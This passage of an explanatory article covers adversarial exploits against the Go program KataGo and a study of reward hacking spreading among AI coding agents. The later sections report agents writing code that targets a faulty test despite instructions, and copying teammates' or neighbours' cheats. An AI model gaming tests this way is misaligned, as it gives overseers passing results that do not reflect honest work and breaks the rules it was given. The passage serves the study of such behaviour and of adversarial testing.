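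This is also why resisting an old attack is weak evidence of safety. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's measured success from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 recorded games by the original opponent, which had not trained against the new network.

### Where Go programs stand now

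KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's website, mentions ongoing training in 2025 to correct blind spots and misjudged positions. In 2026 KataGo released new transformer networks. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against opponents trained to beat them. The 2024 win rates therefore do not show how vulnerable the current version is, but they give no reason to assume that switching to a transformer solved the problem.

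Other rare patterns still cause confident mistakes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can save a group by first letting White capture some stones. A Go network rated one position from this problem 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1. The study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

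Results from a card game also support testing programs against opponents trained to beat them. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent that learned to exploit them. The comparison used one training run per program, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### When AI agents copy an exploit

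Finding KataGo's weakness took thousands of GPU-days of computing, but Pelrine could learn the method from game records. Exploits can spread in a similar way among AI agents that see one another's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete properly. Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it broke the rule against targeting tests to pass the faulty one.

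In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If each of 16 agents had an independent 7% chance of finding a cheat, the chance that at least one would find it is 69%. Because the others can then copy it, the error rate of an agent working alone is a poor guide to the error rate of a team.

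In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Agents may have taken the record both as permission to cheat and as a working example. Permission clearly mattered, because agents copied the same code more often when the record marked it as accepted. The example probably mattered too, since agents also copied rejected code.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. How far cheating spread depended heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings from honest agents, but warnings kept it to 12%. On another problem, none of the other agents cheated.

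The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, though some agents found one themselves. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of the others). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

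These coding agents differ from KataGo's opponents, which were trained only to make KataGo lose. The agents were trying to complete a task, and the faulty test happened to reward a forbidden shortcut. The test's error could spread without any agent trying to make the checker fail. Correcting the test would remove this particular reason to cheat, and Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. But an opponent trained to make the checker fail would go on to look for errors in the hidden tests too.
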